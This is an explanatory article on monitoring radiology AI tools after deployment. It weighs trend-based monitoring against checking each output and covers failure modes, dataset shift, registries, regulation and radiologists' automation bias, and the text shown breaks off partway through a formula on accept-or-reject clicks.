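# Monitoring clinical imaging AI after deployment: following trends or checking each output

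## How imaging AI fails in use and the two ways of watching it

Clinical imaging AI is software that analyses medical images and returns a finding, a measurement or a priority to the doctor who reads them. Typical products mark suspected bleeding on a head CT, measure lung nodules or score mammograms for signs of cancer. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices cleared for sale, of which 777 were for radiology, according to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025). Clearance is based mostly on tests with previously collected images. After installation, the scanners, patients, software and staff all change, and accuracy at the hospital can drift from what the manufacturer reported.

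A hospital can watch for failures in imaging AI in two ways. Trend-based monitoring tracks aggregate figures over time, such as the share of scans the AI flags, and staff investigate when a figure moves outside its expected limits. In per-output checking, a person or another model checks whether each result can be trusted, before or while someone uses it. Which method works better depends on how the AI fails.

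### One head CT from scanner to report

A patient arrives in an emergency department after a fall, and a radiographer takes a head CT. The scanner sends the images to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where the hospital stores and views them. An electronic message then signals that the images are complete. In the system that *Bringing AI to the clinic* (2021) describes, this message both puts the scan on the radiologist's worklist and starts the AI analysis at the same time.

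The next step is routing, because a CT examination holds several series of images and only some suit a given algorithm. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe the Mayo Clinic's system, in which a router reads the text fields stored with each image (the DICOM header) and tags the series, and an orchestration engine launches the matching algorithm. This step is fragile because series names vary and headers can be incomplete, as *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, points out.

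The bleed detector then returns its answer, usually a yes or no with marked images. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish emergency department where the software sent suspicious slices back to PACS labeled "suspected hemorrhage". The researchers took the absence of such slices as a negative result. In a set-up like that, a scan that never reached the software could look the same as a negative one, unless somebody counts what goes in and what comes out.

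If the product also sorts the worklist, flagged scans move up. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021) reported a shorter wait before radiologists opened head CTs from outpatients and inpatients, but no significant reduction for emergency cases. Finally, a radiologist reads the scan and signs the report. In teaching hospitals, a resident often writes a preliminary version first.

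Nearly every step produces something to log, such as the number of scans received, the contents of their headers, whether the algorithm finished, its output and the report's conclusion. There are fewer places to stop a wrong result. Software can reject an unsuitable image before analysis, a second model can examine the same scan, and the radiologist can overrule the output. For four of its algorithms, the Mayo Clinic records the radiologist's decision directly by having radiologists press a button to accept the output, send it for rework or reject it.

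### Counting right and wrong answers

Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial bleed detector on emergency head CTs in Geneva for three months (*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*). They hid its results from the doctors, then compared those results with the senior radiologist's final report.

| | Bleed in final report | No bleed in final report | Total |
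|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 278 | 101 | 379 |
| AI did not flag it | 53 | 1,721 | 1,774 |
| Total | 331 | 1,822 | 2,153 |

Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the AI flagged, here 278 of 331, or 84%. Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it did not flag, 1,721 of 1,822, or about 94%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that were right, 278 of 379, or about 73%. It determines how often a flag wastes a radiologist's time. Prevalence is the share of scans with a bleed, 331 of 2,153, or 15.4%.

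The four quantities are tied together:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence therefore matters a good deal even when the software stays the same. Antulov and colleagues found bleeds in only 63 of 844 Danish scans, a prevalence of 7.5%. Their tool, an early version of a different product, caught 55 of the 63, a slightly better sensitivity than Geneva's. But it also raised 203 false alarms, giving a positive predictive value of 21.3%. With the Geneva tool's sensitivity and specificity at the Danish prevalence, the formula gives a positive predictive value of about 55%, so the lower prevalence alone would account for the drop from 73% to 55%. The rest of the gap comes from the Danish tool's lower specificity of 74%. A hospital that follows only positive predictive value could mistake a period with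 fewer bleeds for a fault in the software.

### Five kinds of failure

The simplest failure is an isolated wrong answer. Calcium and fresh blood both look bright on CT, and calcifications accounted for ten of Geneva's 101 false alarms. One such error is weak evidence of how the AI will perform on the next scan. The five societies note that users typically catch such errors before finalising the report, because nearly all current products assist radiologists rather than replace them.

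A consistent blind spot is a group of cases that the AI repeatedly misses. In Geneva, it was subdural haematoma, a bleed between the brain and its outer covering. The detector flagged 38 of 65 patients who had only this type of bleed (58.5%), against 88% of those with bleeding in the brain tissue alone. Among older subdural bleeds, which look darker on CT, it found two of four subacute and two of eight chronic ones. These last two samples are tiny, but the pattern fits other evidence. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that pooled sensitivity was lowest for subdural bleeds, at 88.4%, although the confidence intervals for the different types overlap. A blind spot is usually present from the day of installation, so it can harm patients without any change in the AI's performance figures.

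Sudden technical breaks are different because they start on a specific date. At the Mayo Clinic, one algorithm stopped running because an image series had been renamed. Cook and colleagues separate technical failures, where the code crashes and produces no output, from algorithmic failures, where the code finishes but the output is useless, such as an outline around the wrong region. A break can also change the software's output without stopping it. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists' (2026) guidance for UK departments, describes an upgrade to a mammography system that tripled the share of women whom the AI marked for recall, to nearly half. Its other example is an update to the AI itself, a lung nodule tool. The old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of the scans that staff compared, and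 in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to alter follow-up.

Gradual drift has no clear start date. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, call it a "soft failure", in contrast to the "hard" kind that a single abnormal input can trigger, and warn that it may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. Calcifications become more common with age, and in the Danish study of head CTs, Antulov and colleagues give their patients' median age of 67 as one possible reason for the many false alarms. As a hypothetical example that neither study measured, a department whose patients grow older over a decade might get more false alarms each year even if its scanner and software stayed the same.

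People can also change how they use the software while the software itself stays the same. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College, a radiographer notices blood on a child's head CT but does not phone anyone, assuming that the AI will move the scan to the top of the list. The tool covers only adults, and the child waits several hours. More ordinary changes include new staff arriving without training and radiologists no longer verifying a tool they have found reliable, a tendency known as automation bias.

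### Images, case mix and the meaning of an image

Several kinds of change cause drift, and they call for different responses. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sorts them by which link between patient and answer has changed. It uses Z for the patient's real anatomy, X for the image of it and Y for the answer the AI should give.

A new scanner, resolution or protocol can make the same anatomy look different in an image, so P(X|Z) changes even though the patients are the same. Castro and colleagues call this acquisition shift. The mammography upgrade is an example, and staff corrected for it by setting a new decision threshold for the new software version.

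The case mix, meaning the patients and examinations that reach the AI, can change. If the patients' ages or habits change, P(Z) changes (population shift). If the disease becomes more or less common, P(Y) changes (prevalence shift). In pure prevalence shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same and only the predictive values change. In practice, sensitivity can also depend on why the scan was requested. Geneva's detector had a sensitivity of 80.6% when the doctor requested the scan for a suspected bleed and 94.1% when the doctor suspected a stroke from a blocked vessel. If the first kind of request became more common, overall sensitivity could fall even though the software was unchanged and performed no worse for either group.

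The third possibility is that the relation between image and disease changes. A disease may appear differently in the body (manifestation shift), or doctors may begin to label the same image differently (annotation shift). *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) gives the example of COVID-19 pneumonia arriving alongside bacterial pneumonia. It adds that a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination would badly overestimate the risk of death afterwards. Castro and colleagues consider these shifts the hardest cases. A team can correct mathematically for a known change in prevalence, but it may have to relabel its data if the labelling policy changes.

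Guan and colleagues use the broader machine-learning terms: covariate shift for a change in P(X), label shift for a change in P(Y), and concept shift for a change in P(Y|X). Under these terms, a new scanner and an older patient population are both covariate shift. This is a drawback for a hospital, because it can recalibrate for a new scanner but must still treat the patients who come.

### Why the correct answer comes late

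All the accuracy measures above need the correct answer, and a hospital rarely has it when the AI gives its result. The AI often finishes before a radiologist has opened the scan. Pathology or follow-up may provide the answer much later, but many patients with a normal scan never have another test. For research, Antulov and colleagues had two senior neuroradiologists read all 844 scans again. They agreed on 842, which makes a strong reference standard, but no department can do that every day.

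The radiologist's report usually serves as a surrogate label in place of ground truth. This worked reasonably well in Geneva, where the radiologists had not seen the AI's results. In ordinary practice radiologists do see them, and a dictation macro may even insert an AI measurement into the report, as in the set-up described in *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting*. The report then partly repeats the output it is supposed to test (incorporation bias). For organ volumes or long-term risk scores, there may be no human estimate to compare with the AI's.

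Per-output checking assesses whether each result is plausible, without needing the correct answer. Radiologists do this by eye. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, use five separately trained bleed detectors and measure confidence in the commercial product's result for each scan by how well the detectors agree with it.

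Trend-based monitoring looks for changes across many cases and does not check individual outputs. Guan and colleagues describe two forms. With labels, an alarm sounds when performance in the current period falls below its baseline by more than a set margin (m(now) < m(baseline) − δ). Without labels, staff compare the current distribution of the AI's outputs with an earlier one and investigate if the distance between them exceeds a threshold ε. The simplest output measure is the share of scans flagged, which in Geneva was 379 of 2,153, or 17.6%. Hospitals often plot figures like this on a control chart, whose limits separate ordinary variation from a likely change. An alarm does not identify what changed, so someone still has to investigate.

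An audit, which periodically checks a sample of outputs against a reference standard, falls between the two. The Royal College distinguishes it from evaluation, which comes before or at deployment, and from monitoring, which is continuous or routine. Its example is a tool for detecting pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. Staff collect the cases where the AI and the report disagree, and an expert decides which was right. If disagreement rose from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles, the department would review the affected cases and watch the tool more closely until it understood the cause. According to the guidance, full expert review may be unnecessary when the aim is to detect change rather than measure accuracy, as long as the method stays the same each time.

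Audit is also closest to what hospitals do now. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States and found that they most often monitored AI by manually comparing its past results with reports. Most of the radiologists' projects had not yet reached full clinical use. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* sets a minimum of one re-evaluation a year, so a fault could go undetected for months.

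Opinion on what to add divides three ways:

- Follow trends: continuous figures pooled across scanners and sites reveal a decline, and its likely local cause, far sooner than a yearly review.
- Check every output: a radiologist needs to know whether to trust the result for this patient, and an average cannot tell them.
- Combine them: check results as they appear, and follow the outcomes of those checks over time as a further trend.

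### What manufacturers and hospitals each have to do

In the UK, the manufacturer is legally responsible for post-market surveillance of its product, while the department that uses it is responsible for local monitoring and clinical governance. The Royal College expects departments to name a person in charge, keep an inventory with software versions, report adverse incidents and ask the supplier how it detects drift.

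European Union law makes a similar distinction. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) sets out the duties for the European Society of Radiology. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must run a surveillance system, report serious incidents and look for patterns in minor ones. The AI Act also requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's life. Hospitals, as "deployers", must follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight, watch for unexpected outputs, keep logs for at least six months and report incidents. The society wants manufacturers to present a review of performance data to hospitals every 6 to 12 months.

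The hospital duties under the AI Act are not yet in force for these products. An amendment moved the high-risk obligations for AI in products under EU safety law to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among those products. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime, but it is unclear how much continuing performance data it has produced. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* (2024) found that surveillance in practice centred on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths. A detector can slowly lose sensitivity without causing any such event that anyone traces to the software. Awareness is also low. In a survey that Cuocolo and colleagues cite, only 29% of respondents who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with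 the device regulation and its surveillance rules.

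## The case for following trends

The first argument for following trends is that checking every output takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a hospital network's AI products return 10,000 results a week and a person spends 30 seconds confirming each one. That takes about 83 hours a week, which is more than two full-time jobs, and costs roughly $430,000 a year at an assumed $100 an hour. The 30 seconds is also an assumption. At ten seconds a result, the work would take 28 hours a week, and at two minutes it would take 333.

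Radiologists read most of these scans anyway, so checking the AI's results adds less work than the 83-hour figure suggests. Radiologists who have just searched a head CT for blood can quickly see whether the AI's result matches their own. Recording the answer with a click might take three seconds, or about eight hours a week for 10,000 results. The full 83 hours applies when checking is a separate job, such as when a second person reopens the images or a radiologist verifies an organ volume that nobody would have measured by hand. Fang and colleagues, who want a machine to assess each output, agree that human verification is a burden. They argue that inaccurate tools force doctors to check every result meticulously, which adds to the mental workload that the product was supposed to reduce.

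Following a trend avoids much of this work, because software does the comparing and people look only at what does not match. *Using a Large Language Model for Postdeployment Monitoring of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence* examined a commercial detector of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. A language model classified the radiologists' reports on 11,999 scans, and its answer differed from the detector's in 373 of them, or 3.1%. Checking every scan at 30 seconds each would take 100 hours, while spending five minutes on each disagreement would take 31 hours. The saving disappears if a disagreement takes more than about 16 minutes to settle. However, staff who only want to follow the trend can count the disagreements and leave most of them unreviewed until the count rises.

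The proportion was similar at Northwell Health. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the AI matched the radiologists in 97.8% of 32,501 scans over 18 months. They disagreed on about 715 scans, or about 40 a month across the whole health system.

Direct comparisons of the labour are scarce. The most striking is second-hand, from *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, a blog post by Balci for deepc, which sells monitoring software. Balci recounts a March 2026 webinar in which Geraldine Dean, a consultant radiologist who leads AI work at an NHS trust and for the diagnostics company Unilabs, described a neurological product that returns more than 100 findings per case. Across 100,000 cases, extraction with a language model's help took three days, while human review was still unfinished on day 64. Balci does not say how many people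 did the reviewing, how many hours they worked or how accurate either method was, so these elapsed times are anecdotal and can't show how much labour was saved. It is easy to believe that extraction saved labour, though, because even at 30 seconds a case, too little time to review 100 findings, human review would take 833 hours.

### The trouble with the agree button

Some hospitals try to make checking easy by giving radiologists a button to record whether they agree with the AI. Several of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed had little faith in it. One refused to call it monitoring because only some people click, and those who do tend to mark the errors and skip the normal results. Another observed that vendors sell AI as a way to reduce radiologists' work, but clicking on every case adds to it.

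Balci also reports that Dean's team measured the problem. In a set of cases where the radiologists and the AI were known to agree every time, the button clicks showed 70% agreement. A department that relied on the button would have concluded that its radiologists disagreed with the product in nearly a third of cases. On 1,000 CT scans for pulmonary embolism, figures that a language model extracted from the reports were closer to the judgement of four independent radiologists than the clicks were. If the account is accurate, asking people to confirm every result takes time and produces poor data.

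### Changes that no single reader can see

A radiologist who checks results one at a time also sees too few of them to notice a modest decline, and hiring more staff would not solve this. If a tool disagreed with the report in 3% of scans before a scanner upgrade and 5% after it, a radiologist who reads 50 of these scans a week would go from an average of 1.5 disagreements a week to 2.5. Chance alone moves the weekly count by at least that much. A department that pools 2,000 scans a week would go from an average of 60 disagreements to 100. Its count would normally stay within about 15 of the average, so the increase would stand out in the first week.

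Dana Smetherman, chief executive of the American College of Radiology, makes the same point about CT slice thickness in Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. Individual radiologists may struggle to notice in real time that a change in thickness has affected the AI, but pooled data can link the decline in performance to a particular scanner or protocol.

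Following trends can also reveal changes in how radiologists respond to the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a pulmonary embolism detector. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Each radiologist read only about 250 of the scans on average. If the AI flagged a tenth of those, a typical radiologist would have rejected seven or eight of 25 flags at the early rate and three at the later one. Over many months, they could easily have missed the shift. It is visible in the pooled data, but the radiologists may have either learned when to trust the tool or stopped questioning it. Patient mortality did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of how well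 radiologists read scans.

A smaller experiment also supports following trends. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two chest X-ray products at two NHS trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's output on 180 X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed flat at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, as estimated by the fitted model (P = 0.02). None of the four readers there crossed the limits on their individual control charts, so the rise was statistically significant only in the pooled analysis. Four readers is a small sample, and Luis and colleagues caution that rising agreement could reflect either justified trust in the AI or automation bias.

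### How radiologists monitor AI now

When Chow and colleagues held their interviews, between April and June 2024, ten of the 16 radiologists were not monitoring any AI. Most described what they had done when they first evaluated a product and how they might extend it. The researchers had approached 36 radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so an average department probably did less. (Chow, who conducted the interviews, worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the participants, which may have made for franker answers or for kinder ones.)

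The methods were mostly improvised. One group had its radiologists add a structured code to each chest X-ray report for later comparison with the AI's output. Others saved odd cases in a folder on the image archive or reported them through a form they opened with a QR code. Two surveyed staff and patients. Only one radiologist, in the United States, used software to extract diagnoses from reports and compare them with the AI's output at scale.

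The most common complaint was a lack of time and money. One radiologist had done the monitoring without pay or recognised hours. Another said the vendor had not suggested how to monitor the AI or set up a way to send feedback. Data-sharing approvals were slow, and scan records often lacked details such as ethnicity, which made it hard to look for bias.

This evidence supports the claim that manual checking lapses when nobody pays for it. It is weaker support for following trends instead, because hardly anyone in the study had tried that. Some participants also distrusted the automated methods. One argued that if software misreads the reports, the department has two unknowns, the AI's accuracy and the software's.

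### A national registry for AI performance

The most developed service of this kind is Assess-AI, which the American College of Radiology launched in November 2024. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a participating site submits details of the examination, the AI's results, patient demographics and the text of the radiology report. Before submitting the data, the site uses software on its own premises to remove identifying information other than the examination date. A language model then extracts the finding from each report to serve as a surrogate label, and the registry calculates the concordance rate.

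Each site can compare its figures with a national benchmark and with similar facilities, matched by region, type, trauma level and urban or rural setting. No hospital can build these comparisons alone, and they help identify why performance has dropped. If concordance falls at one hospital but holds steady at others using the same product, the cause is probably local, whereas a fall at every site after a software release suggests a problem with the product.

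The registry covers 12 uses, which the American College of Radiology listed in a 2026 announcement:

- **Head and neck:** intracranial haemorrhage, large vessel occlusion (a blocked major artery in the brain), brain mass effect, obstructive hydrocephalus and cervical spine fracture.
- **Chest and abdomen:** pulmonary embolism, pneumothorax, pleural effusion, misplaced tubes and pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen).
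- **Other measurements:** bone age and breast density.

*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes how a hospital might use the service. Staff look at the dashboards monthly and set thresholds that trigger a review of individual cases. If concordance drops, they filter the results by scanner and software version to find where the drop began. A reviewer can then open the discordant cases on the hospital's own system, with the images, report and AI output side by side, and decide whether the report or the AI was wrong.

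Sites new to the College's registries pay $500 to register. The participation fee ranges from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations. At $100 an hour, the top fee would pay for only 125 hours of checking, or a week and a half of the workload in the opening example. The participation fee does not include the hospital's staff time or the work of connecting its systems.

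The number of participating health systems is harder to establish. An undated Radiology Business article, which may now be well out of date, reported that four were fully live and dozens more were signing contracts or connecting their systems. Benchmarks are more useful when more sites contribute, and four health systems spread over a dozen uses and several competing products would leave almost no sites in some comparisons.

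### What the professional bodies ask for

In 2026 the American College of Radiology's council also approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. It recommends that each practice form a governance group with at least one physician who uses AI, keep an inventory of its AI tools and test each one on local data against criteria agreed in advance. A brief passage on monitoring recommends that practices set up a way to track performance, use performance reports and review possible AI-related complications in their existing peer-review meetings. Practices may also track how often radiologists override the AI.

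The practice parameter sets no thresholds, review interval or rule for switching off a failing tool. The College's announcement tells sites to "define stop rules", so each practice has to write its own. The document describes itself as educational and does not establish a legal standard of care. It recommends that only physicians who can accurately assess an output use the technology, so it does not let trends replace judgement about individual results.

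The Royal College of Radiologists gives UK departments more practical detail, in four steps: list the tools, decide what to monitor, collect the data and act on problems. The second step covers people (whether staff use the AI as intended), process (whether it handles all the relevant scans promptly) and product (whether it finds what it should). For the third, the Royal College recommends auditing outputs against a reference standard where possible, tracking disagreement between AI and radiologists, comparing scanners and watching for changes in patients or referrals. Between full audits, departments can follow simpler figures, such as the share of scans flagged. Each department decides how often to audit and what should trigger action, with closer attention to high-risk uses, so that monitoring does not take up the time that AI saves.

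Its view that experts need not settle every disagreement, provided the method stays constant, matters a good deal to the case for trends. A little algebra shows why it is reasonable. Let *a* be the share of scans on which the AI is wrong and *e* the share on which the comparison label is wrong. For a yes-or-no finding, the two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent:

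observed disagreement = a(1 − e) + e(1 − a) = e + a(1 − 2e)

If the label error is 2% and the AI's error rate rises from 3% to 8%, observed disagreement rises from 4.9% to 9.7%. Both figures overstate the AI's error rate, but the increase of 4.8 points is close to the true increase of 5. The labeling method has to stay constant, because a change in label error can look like a change in the AI. If the AI's error rate stays at 3% but the hospital switches to worse software for reading reports, which raises the label error to 7%, disagreement rises to 9.6%. The chart then looks almost exactly as it would if the AI's error rate had risen to 8%.

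Independence is the shakier assumption, because of incorporation bias. The falling rejection rate that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found could mean that radiologists defer to the AI more each year. If so, disagreement can drop while the AI gets worse. The department's method would stay the same on paper, but its labels would increasingly reflect the AI's output.

European law leaves open how far a hospital may rely on trends. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* points out that "human oversight" under the AI Act could mean confirming each output, such as a detected lesion, or reviewing logs to check that the system works properly. A hospital that plans its staffing around log review risks regulators deciding that the term requires confirming each output.

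### What the savings leave out

Cheaper monitoring is better only if it catches harmful failures in time to act, and the opening arithmetic omits several costs, most obviously infrastructure. Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice, runs background monitoring on all its deployed AI tools, according to Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*. Smaller organisations may not be able to do the same. The Royal College of Radiologists acknowledges that some NHS trusts lack the software to extract findings from reports, and suggests targeted manual review instead, which it says can give equivalent assurance on a smaller scale. The claim of equivalence seems generous, because a small sample cannot reveal a small change.

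Even a working monitoring system needs upkeep. In the simulation by Luis and colleagues, the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers lost two of the three kinds of monitoring at one trust because they extracted its data too late. They did not measure costs or staffing, and several of them work for the platform's maker. Coombs and colleagues expect staff time to concentrate around installation, scanner upgrades and new software versions, and say that dashboards reduce manual auditing over time. They give no figures for staff hours to support this, and two of the three work for the College, which charges for the registry.

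Trend charts also produce false alarms. Luis and colleagues set the limits on each chart of AI outputs so that a stable product would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm during the study. Using separate charts for every finding, they recorded four signals and accept that some may have been due to chance. Dean's team runs 15 AI products, so four charts for each would make 60. If every chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, staff would face about three a month. At one working day per investigation, false alarms would take up 36 days a year. Wider limits would reduce the number but slow detection.

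A true alarm takes longer to deal with than a false one. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, favour a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, in which people supervise the system and step in when an alert requires it. In their example, a scanner receives a software update in week 6 and the monitored figure crosses its threshold in week 7. Staff pause the AI, repair the image processing and test it again, and the figure returns to normal in week 10. While the AI is paused, somebody has to triage that scanner's images without it.

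The idea that monitoring prevents harm is still mostly an assumption. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, concluded that direct evidence from live monitoring remains limited and that the strongest of it comes from a few studies, largely in high-income countries. The pulmonary embolism study that makes following trends look so easy also provides the best argument against relying on them alone. Its monitor took about three weeks, or some 550 scans at that study's volume, to reveal a drop of two to three percentage points in specificity. The clearest benefit to patients came from following up individual results. In 111 cases the detector reported a clot and the language model found none in the radiologist's report. The system raised an alert in 29 of them because the radiologist had not engaged with the AI's result, and four of those patients had an embolism that the report had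 missed. Four cases in 11,999 are too few to show up in a trend.

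## The case for checking each output

A trend alarm sounds only after a fault has affected enough patients to move an average. Suppose a bleed detector loses ten percentage points of sensitivity in an emergency department like Geneva's, where 15.4% of head CTs showed a bleed. If the trend monitor needs 550 scans to detect the drop, about as many as the pulmonary embolism monitor needed, some 85 patients with bleeds are scanned before the alarm. The AI misses eight or nine more of them than it would have before the fault. Radiologists may catch those bleeds anyway, but the alarm can help these patients only if staff reread their scans.

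Checking each result can help the patient whose scan is being read. It can also catch errors from a constant blind spot, which never shows up as a change in a trend. In *RAISE*, Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) recommend such checks for individual failures, alongside monitoring over time. Akshay Chaudhari, co-director of a Stanford lab that evaluates radiology AI, points out that comparing AI outputs with finished reports works only in retrospect (quoted in Carey, *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*).

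Hospitals can check a result in three ways. The radiologist can read the scan and see whether the AI's answer fits, which takes little extra work but leaves no record of whether the AI was right. Software can ask the radiologist to accept or reject the answer and store the reply, which adds a record but relies on the same judgement. A second program can estimate how far to trust the answer. This does not depend on anyone's attention, but the program can fail on the same scans as the AI.

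### Radiologists catching the AI's mistakes

On head CT, the radiologist's reading can work very well as a check on the AI. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial bleed detectors with the reports of radiologists who could see the detectors' results, across 67 Moscow hospitals. Of the 3,409 scans, 1,101 had a bleed. The AI missed 45 bleeds, all of which the radiologists reported. It also raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists raised four. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds that the AI had flagged, so they sometimes trusted it too little.

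The two experts who set the reference standard found no bleed in the sample that both the AI and the radiologist had missed. However, they could see the radiologists' reports and the AI's results, so they could easily have overlooked one. Radiologists also chose whether to use the AI, so some of the 45 catches may have come from radiologists who never looked at the AI's wrong result.

### What a wrong answer does to the reader

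Experiments that deliberately show readers wrong suggestions give less reason to rely on readers to catch errors. In the best-known one, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

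These numbers compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the same readers would have graded those 12 mammograms without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures do not apply directly to practice. An AI that is wrong on 30% of cases would also be a poor product.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten NHS breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader found 71% of these unaided but only 39% with the AI. Eye tracking also showed that readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points with the AI, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47 without it.

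False alarms did less damage than missed cancers. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can examine a wrong mark and dismiss it, but nothing prompts them to look again at a cancer the AI missed. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers want vendors to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers, without adding marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

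The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Nearly a quarter of the cases were cancers that the AI had missed, far more than in ordinary screening, and the AI round always came second. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience working with AI. Even so, these seasoned readers lost almost half of their ability to catch the AI's misses.

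Experience seems to protect better against false alarms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, showed nine radiologists 20 scans of the brain's arteries, half of which had at least one false aneurysm mark from the AI. Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain that no aneurysm was present in 19 of 30 readings of these spots. With the marks visible, that fell to seven of 30, while the three most experienced readers stayed at 19. Two of the nine said they would feel bound to follow up an AI mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Many also assumed that the product was tuned to miss very little, which is a dangerous assumption given what happened to the mammography readers.

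However, in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one. They may have been more willing to contradict a machine than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), because the AI had lower specificity.

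### Reading the scan first

In a 2026 experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, radiologists followed some wrong AI recommendations even when they had read the scan first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the experiment, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong recommendation first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it after an initial reading, they changed a correct assessment to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

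The second figure is more worrying because it counts only readers who had the right answer and gave it up, whereas a reader who sees the AI's output first might have chosen the same wrong category anyway. The experiment had six readers and an artificially high error rate, so it cannot show how often this happens in a clinic. But it suggests that reading the image before seeing the AI's output protects much less than one would hope.

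In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane still advises residents to read the images before opening the AI's output and calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring. The Milan experiment, which Pesapane led, gives that claim only weak support. A better reason for the advice is that a written first reading records what the radiologist thought before the AI could influence it.

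*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, also compared answers before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students). At those rates, feedback improves overall accuracy as long as the AI is right on more than about 26% of images. Readers can therefore be more accurate on average with AI and still be poor at catching its errors.

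Explanations might help. In Milan, both rates roughly halved, to 17.8% and 17.2%, in sessions with heatmaps showing which parts of the image influenced the AI's output. These sessions came last, so practice may account for part of the improvement. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a randomised study in which explanations did not reduce the harm from biased AI predictions. It also notes that heatmaps often locate disease poorly on chest X-rays.

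A radiologist who has seen the AI's result is only a partly independent check on it, and this check seems weakest when the AI reports no findings.

### What a click records

Accept-or-reject buttons inherit this problem. Patchy and inaccurate clicking aside, they record a judgement made after seeing the AI's answer. Let *a* be the share of AI results that are wrong and *d* the share of those wrong results that readers accept. If readers never reject a correct result:

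rejection rate = a(1 − d)

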